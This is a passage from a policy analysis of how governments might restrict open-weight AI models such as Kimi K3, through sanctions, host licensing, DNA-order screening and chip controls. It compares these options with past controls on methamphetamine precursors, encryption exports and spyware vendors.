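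Stricter limits also affect ordinary customers. A company that tests its software by sending thousands of similar requests may appear to be copying the model, and researchers lose useful evidence when a laboratory hides a model's reasoning. Laboratories accept some of these drawbacks because they have a strong commercial interest in preventing copying.

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their developers. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that he also expressed support for open-source models in general. The restriction that took effect in November applied to chips.

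Sanctions could stop American companies from doing business with Moonshot, which would then lose revenue and partners, but they would not remove K3 from the computers of people who already have it. Z.AI has released several strong models since the Commerce Department restricted its access to American technology in January 2025, which suggests that a blacklisted developer can continue its work. The threat of sanctions may be most useful for deterring a developer that wants foreign customers or investors. However, the government would first need convincing evidence of copying, and the best evidence is in the private records of the developer's competitors.

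### The Kimi K3 licence

Because K3 needs expensive hardware, most people who want to use it will go through an inference host, which could refuse service or keep records. There are many more hosts than chip designers, but hosts are still far easier to find than individual users.

Moonshot's licence gives the government an additional way to reach hosts, because those with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with the company. Webster and Xu call this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. With earlier open-weight models, a host could usually download the files and start selling access without contacting the developer.

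Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat downloading an open-weight model as receiving information, which the government has limited power to prohibit. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a business transaction. The government could prohibit American hosts from signing such a contract by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. It could also use a little-tested Commerce Department power to block technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries.

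The contract could also support more limited rules. An agency might let American hosts offer K3 if they verify their customers and keep records of suspected cyberattacks. This would preserve some of the model's benefits for defenders and give the government information that a ban would not.

But American regulators have this leverage only because Moonshot chose to include that clause in K3's licence. Companies using K3 for their own work don't need an agreement, and neither do hosts below the revenue threshold. If regulators used the clause to exclude Moonshot, other developers would have a reason to leave similar clauses out of their licences, and hosts could switch to a model without one.

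### Bans on Chinese models

K3's release led to talk of much broader restrictions. SiliconANGLE cites a 20 July report that the Trump administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open-source models, and says officials quickly distanced themselves from it.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* quotes Amodei's main practical objection to a ban, that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." A ban would stop an American bank from using K3 for customer service but would hardly affect a ransomware group in another country. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect companies such as Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He called for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models.

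Amodei's objection holds for a ban on business use, but it is weaker against rules for hosts, because attackers can be customers of legitimate businesses. For example, if Hugging Face had noticed the requests the malware sent to its Qwen service in 2025, it could have blocked them and told the victims. Attackers could move to a host in a country without such rules, so the benefit would depend on how many were too careless or unskilled to do so.

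Another option is to make hosts liable for damage if they fail to take reasonable precautions. This would increase the share of the harm that hosts pay for, as in Commey's model of developers' incentives. Liability would also be easier to enforce against an American cloud company than against a developer in Beijing. The difficulty is deciding which precautions are reasonable. If the standard is vague, hosts may refuse lawful security work, as closed models did after the Hugging Face break-in.

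### What clouds and hubs can check

The November rule already makes chip suppliers and data centres find out more about their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says a chip exporter should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

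These checks show whether a Chinese company is behind a large order, but they reveal very little about misuse. A criminal with a local bank account who rents eight chips would pass. To detect an attack, a host would have to monitor what customers do with a model, and many businesses rent their own machines so that nobody else can read their data. A reasonable compromise would require identity checks for anyone who rents enough hardware to run the largest models, but content monitoring only where the host runs the model itself.

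Identity checks on cloud customers would also help measure how much computing power China rents. ChinaTalk, which calls for a know-your-customer scheme, says uncertainty about rented chips is one of the main reasons its estimate of China's computing power is so rough. Better records would also make it easier to tell whether the November rule was working. Small cloud companies would find the paperwork hardest to afford.

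Model hubs are easier to regulate because there are only a few large ones. A hub could refuse models that advertise the removal of safeguards against weapons, or ask uploaders to verify their identities. Reviewing the roughly 29,000 repositories that Tech Against Terrorism found, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,800 hours, or less than three years' work for one person. A large hub could easily afford that, though uploaders could repost the models under less obvious names.

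Deciding what to remove is harder, since many altered models pose little danger. A hub can do the most good by checking a powerful new model before listing it, but would need the developer's cooperation and probably a government laboratory to run the tests.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is one of the most important materials for a biological attack. Dozens of companies worldwide make it to order from a sequence that the customer sends them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to screening orders and say they account for about 80% of commercial capacity.

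The company screens both the order and the customer. Software compares each sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any worrying match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to a private address. The company keeps records and can report suspicious orders to the authorities.

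The US does not yet require all suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised proper enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would direct the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory for suppliers, whoever the customer is.

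The European Commission proposed compulsory checks on orders and customers in its Biotech Act of December 2025, which the European Parliament and member states must approve before it can take effect. The UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. Where screening is voluntary, suppliers who take it seriously pay for staff and lose some time on each flagged order, while a less careful competitor can avoid both. A legal requirement would remove that advantage within the country that imposed it.

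Tests have found serious weaknesses in screening and shown that it can be improved. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants that some screening software missed. Before publishing, the team worked with software makers to correct the problem, and the updated software caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The test was done entirely on computers, so it measured how well the software recognised sequences, not how carefully companies handled real orders.

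### Why a physical bottleneck can last

Screening orders for laboratory materials can still work after a model has spread. One person can copy a model's weights for a million others at almost no cost, but each person who wants to use the model's advice in a laboratory still has to obtain materials, and a supplier can refuse each order.

Repeated orders give suppliers several chances to notice a problem. If a project required four suspicious orders and suppliers had an independent 50% chance of stopping each one, they would stop the project about 94% of the time. The real figure could be far lower, because a method that gets past one supplier may get past others. An attacker can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, which is why governments want every supplier to screen.

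Governments can also improve the screening of orders for laboratory supplies after a dangerous model is released, whereas they can't improve the safeguards in weights that are already published. An update to the screening software applies to the next order regardless of which model the customer used. Suppliers will probably need updates often, since better AI tools may help attackers avoid detection.

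DNA screening doesn't cover every biological threat, because some pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory collections. Cyberattacks need no biological materials, so there is no equivalent check for them. The need for physical materials is a good reason to worry somewhat less about open-weight models in biology, but only if governments enforce the checks on those materials.

### Does restriction push risk out of sight?

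Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models may move danger to places where nobody can see it. If people have no legal, supervised alternative, some will use unofficial copies and others will turn to suppliers not bound by Western rules. Countries without their own chips will also depend more on foreign cloud companies. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries have public cloud centres and only 30 of those offer AI chips.

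Gomes's evidence for displacement includes chip smuggling and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that restrictions increase total harm. An office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot to write a report is very different from an attacker who has to find and run a large model alone.

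Whether restriction backfires depends on how many attackers give up. Suppose a government stops hosts from offering a model. A share *g* of the attackers who used those hosts give up, and the rest run private copies. If hosts would have stopped a share *h* of them and police can stop a share *p* of those with private copies, the restriction reduces the number who succeed in avoiding detection only if

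(1 − *g*)(1 − *p*) < 1 − *h*

With the invented detection rates used earlier, 20% for monitored services and 2% for private copies, at least 19% of the attackers would have to give up for the result to be an improvement. That seems likely for a model as hard to run as K3, but much less likely for one that fits on a laptop. If hosts didn't monitor anyone, even a few attackers giving up would be an improvement, because no supervision would be lost.

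Gomes accepts that supervised alternatives, such as cheap access to monitored cloud services, could reduce displacement. This is a good argument for combining restrictions with vetted access for hospitals, universities and poorer countries. The argument doesn't apply equally to all restrictions. For example, a chip control that delays the next open-weight model doesn't push anyone onto a private copy of that model, because it doesn't exist yet.

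### Putting the rules into the chips

Gomes prefers to let weights circulate widely and build safeguards into the hardware that runs them. Chips would provide attestation, a cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a computer is using. A data centre could then show an inspector that it was following agreed rules without revealing its customers' data. Chips might also record large training runs, limit work that lacks such proof, or report their location. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system.

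Location reports look like the most useful part in the near term. If chips regularly sent proof that they were still in Malaysia, hiding a missing shipment would be much harder than it is with occasional visits by auditors. Manufacturers could add this feature to new chips, but smugglers would try to disable it, and it would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

Hardware controls are much less promising against the misuse of published models. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so a limit on large training runs would miss it. A limit low enough to catch it would affect almost every student and small company that fine-tunes a model. Small models also run on home computers, so a complete system of controls would have to monitor a huge number of personal machines.

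Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties pose problems. A government that could decide which programs a chip may run might use that power against journalists or political opponents. China would also have little reason to trust American chips that send data to a foreign inspector, and the November rule gives Chinese developers more reason to use Huawei chips instead. If they switch, fewer large training runs will use hardware that the United States and its allies could ask manufacturers to modify.

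## What earlier attempts to control suppliers achieved

Governments have long restricted private suppliers of dangerous goods. In 1995 the United States cut off much of the supply of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, and the drug became scarce for several months. US export limits on encryption software kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, but determined users got it anyway. Commercial spyware companies found new investors after the United States blacklisted the best-known of them.

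### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

Methamphetamine makers usually start from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Making these precursors requires a large industrial process, so few companies do it. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors that illegal US laboratories used.

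Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but can study somewhat like a deliberate test. With ordinary policing, it is hard to know whether a change in arrests caused a change in the drug market or resulted from one. The shutdown was a known, sudden and very large change, so they could compare the months before and after it.

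| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
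| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

If hospital admissions halved at once and then returned steadily to their earlier level over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a good result for closing two companies. But the whole country lost the suppliers at the same time, so there were no unaffected states to compare with, and other changes in the drug market may have affected how quickly admissions rose again.

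Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to the small number of suppliers. They warned that it may be hard to repeat for drugs with "less centralized sources of supply", such as cocaine and heroin (quoted in Shostack, *It's hard to change a market*).

### How drug makers adapted

Federal law had regulated bulk ephedrine powder since 1988, but not tablets. When the government restricted ephedrine tablets, producers turned to other medicines. Later laws limited sales of those medicines but exempted blister packs. According to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), each federal law led producers to switch to a still-unregulated source.

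Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy. They acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had limits with those that didn't yet. The limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about a quarter. Consumption did not measurably change, and neither did the price after adjusting for quality. Users were apparently getting the drug elsewhere, and the DEA saw more of it coming from Mexico.

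Other research suggests that the effects of controls on large suppliers can last longer than 18 months. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies by another team, led by James Cunningham. After Mexico closed a company accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine in 2007, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Some controls had effects for up to eight years, including a 2006 American rule on sodium permanganate, which cocaine makers could substitute for an already regulated chemical. But the four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect on methamphetamine use.

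Giommoni considers the studies a major contribution but finds that they pay too little attention to other explanations for sudden market changes. Similar rules also had very different results. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about 20% after each of two rules. The researchers suggest that sophisticated criminal groups had replaced small producers, in which case regulation made the problem worse.

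Methamphetamine traffickers are still adapting to controls on precursor chemicals. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reports that from 2014 to 2021 they relied increasingly on a different family of precursors instead of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Some of these alternatives then came under international control, and by 2024 ephedrine and pseudoephedrine again made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors authorities seized.

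### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption products as munitions and rarely let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A computer trying a billion keys a second could test every 40-bit key in 18 minutes. It would need more than two years to test every 56-bit key and about 10²² years to test every 128-bit key.

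The US government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions of their products with weak encryption or none. Many companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to their American customers too.

The controls did much less to stop individuals. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years without charging him, and its investigation could not have recalled the program.

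The rules were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk. Karn sued on free speech grounds, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

Critics did better in two later cases. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, won before a federal appeals panel in May 1999. The panel held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. These cases may not help someone who wants to publish a dangerous model, because nobody can read billions of weights to exchange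 ideas the way programmers read source code.

The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. It moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence in 1998, and announced in September 1999 that it would remove nearly all limits on retail products. The final rules of January 2000 also allowed exports of publicly available source code. American export law now makes a similar exception for published model weights.

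### What the encryption controls delayed

The controls delayed strong encryption in the products that most people used, so customers who never thought about encryption often went without it. This probably had some value for intelligence agencies, since many of their targets would have used whatever came with their software. But *A Milestone in Encryption Control* judges that the controls were becoming less and less effective at stopping the spread of cryptography in the early 1990s. Criminals who wanted strong encryption could get it. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling encryption products, and a study at George Washington University found that these were about as good as American ones on average.

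The economic cost is less clear. Kehl and colleagues, who wrote for a think tank that supports strong encryption, cite a forecast that the controls would cost the United States $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. They also say that ending the controls helped start the internet economy. But Bernstein points out on his blog, cr.yp.to (2024), that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. The government had been more lenient with software that protected financial information, which may be why online shops could grow under the controls.

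Some of the damage appeared in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could make some browsers fall back on weak export-grade keys. Software still supported these keys some 15 years after companies stopped needing them. Attackers could break such a key within hours and steal passwords.

No one has estimated how encryption would have spread without the controls, so there are no figures comparable to the before-and-after ones for methamphetamine. The foreign products are good evidence that the controls failed to contain the technology, but they don't show how many more people abroad would have used it sooner if there had been no controls.

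### Spyware companies after the blacklist

Spyware secretly gives someone access to another person's phone or computer. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, sell governments phone-hacking tools that few of them could develop alone. Governments have used such products against journalists and diplomats as well as criminals.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli companies NSO and Candiru on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to supply them with technology, but the listing did not by itself stop Americans from investing in them. In March 2024 the US Treasury imposed broader financial sanctions on people and companies in the Intellexa spyware consortium. Such targets are hard to define. The Atlantic Council's *Markets Matter* (2024), for example, has to distinguish between an Intellexa group, an Intellexa alliance and a wider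 consortium.

The Atlantic Council has also tried to map the whole market. Its *Mythical Beasts* (2024) found 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. An update by Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), also called *Mythical Beasts*, raised the count to 561 in 46 countries. Vendors in both editions changed their names and moved between jurisdictions. Candiru is now Saito Tech, and the Italian company Hacking Team, which had a large leak of its documents, now operates as Memento Labs.

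Americans kept investing in spyware companies while the United States led the crackdown on them. The number of American investors in the data rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. Early in 2025, an American company invested in Candiru, which was still on the US Entity List. In October, NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of the company.

Resellers make the trade harder to trace. Graham and colleagues identified ten in Mexico alone that sold NSO's products to government buyers, apparently using misleading contracts to hide what they were selling and who had made it. In another *Mythical Beasts* brief, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) call for more precise policies towards such intermediaries, because some also do legitimate security research and defensive work.

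Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for this market. It produced a voluntary code of practice for governments in April 2025. The market data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the code has changed anything.

The data are also weak evidence about the blacklist's effect. Only 43 of the 130 entities newly added to the data were founded in 2024, and many of the others were found because the researchers looked harder. The data don't count sales or victims, and there is no similar market without a blacklist to compare with. NSO may have lost a lot of business because of the listing while its rivals grew. The records do establish that a listed company could still raise money in the United States, a gap that the government could close by restricting investment as well as exports.

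### How AI compares

| Feature | Drug precursors | Encryption | Spyware | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Every batch needs more chemicals | Almost nothing | Low, but a copy stops working as phone makers fix flaws | Almost nothing once the weights are public |
| Capable suppliers | Two had over half the supply | Over 500 foreign companies by 1999 | Dozens of vendors | A handful at the frontier, more within months |
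| Physical inputs | Essential | An ordinary computer | Ordinary computers | Thousands of chips to train; far fewer to run; laboratory materials for a biological attack |
| Value of delay | Fewer people in hospital for a time | Some for intelligence agencies | Time to fix phones | Time to fix software and prepare other defences |

AI chips look like the best equivalent of ephedrine, because their supply is even more concentrated. But a laboratory uses up its ephedrine with each batch, so a shortage soon affects production. Because chips can keep working for years, Chinese developers can go on training models with the ones they already have, and chip controls will mostly limit how quickly they expand. The effect of chip controls should therefore be slower and less dramatic than that of the DEA's shutdown, but it may last longer, since building a rival chip industry takes far more time than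 finding another source of cold medicine.

Published weights are much closer to PGP, since nobody can recall either. The comparison is weaker before publication, because very few organisations can train a frontier model, whereas a student in the 1990s could write a good encryption program on an ordinary computer.

Hosted models have more in common with spyware, because customers depend on the supplier to keep the product working. A government that can reach the supplier can therefore cut off the supplier's customers, as the United States did with Fable. Spyware has been hard to control partly because many customers are governments, which can protect their suppliers. Criminals who want an AI model for ransomware cannot protect its supplier, but the model usually also has many lawful customers, so the supplier still has a commercial reason to resist controls.

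Delay can also help more with AI than it did with methamphetamine. When the drug supply recovered, demand was still there and the harm returned, whereas a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has fixed it. If defenders need 12 months to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, and they have the model from the start, delaying its public release by six months halves the time attackers have to use it against those flaws, and delaying it by 12 months eliminates that time. This benefit of the adaptation buffer depends on defenders using the delay.

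### Resilience or nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should focus on resilience. They use the term to mean acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or bans on open weights.

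Their practical objection, like Toner's, is that nonproliferation will get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They add that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile, partly because everyone would rely on a few models, and partly because relying on secrecy leaves people unprepared when a capability leaks.

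Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A model asked to write an email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links go. Checks based on this information work whichever model wrote the email. This approach fits their view that AI will change society gradually, over decades, which would leave time to build such defences.

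*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for nonproliferation. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that threats of retaliation can deter states but not terrorists, so dangerous AI capabilities have to be kept from terrorists. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, developers to protect their model weights from theft, and AI companies to build in safeguards and check who uses dangerous capabilities.

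Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that defence will keep up, because vaccines take too long to develop and the operators of power grids and water systems are slow to update their equipment. They think the United States and China could cooperate to keep AI from terrorists, because rival states have done so before with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The methamphetamine evidence supports them on physical inputs. Governments can get large results by acting against a few big suppliers, and even a temporary shortage can prevent a lot of harm. The evidence also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since producers kept finding sources the rules had missed. Retail limits inconvenienced millions of ordinary customers without measurably reducing drug use, and rules for every small AI developer or user could easily have the same result.

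The encryption case is the strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of published software. It shows that such controls leak, but it is much weaker evidence on whether leaks are acceptable. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread was good for most of the world. But a control that delayed the spread of a model that could help someone start an epidemic could be worthwhile even if it held for only a year.

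The history of spyware offers little support for either nonproliferation or resilience. The United States blacklisted spyware vendors without cutting off their funding, so the case is a poor test of determined nonproliferation. Phone makers have spent years fixing the flaws that spyware uses, and vendors have kept finding new ones. These fixes make attacks harder but have not ended them.

Both sides have reason to support screening orders for synthetic DNA, because screening restricts a physical material and works whichever model an attacker used. If the history of ephedrine controls is a guide, attackers will switch to materials the rules don't cover, and regulators will have to keep extending the rules.
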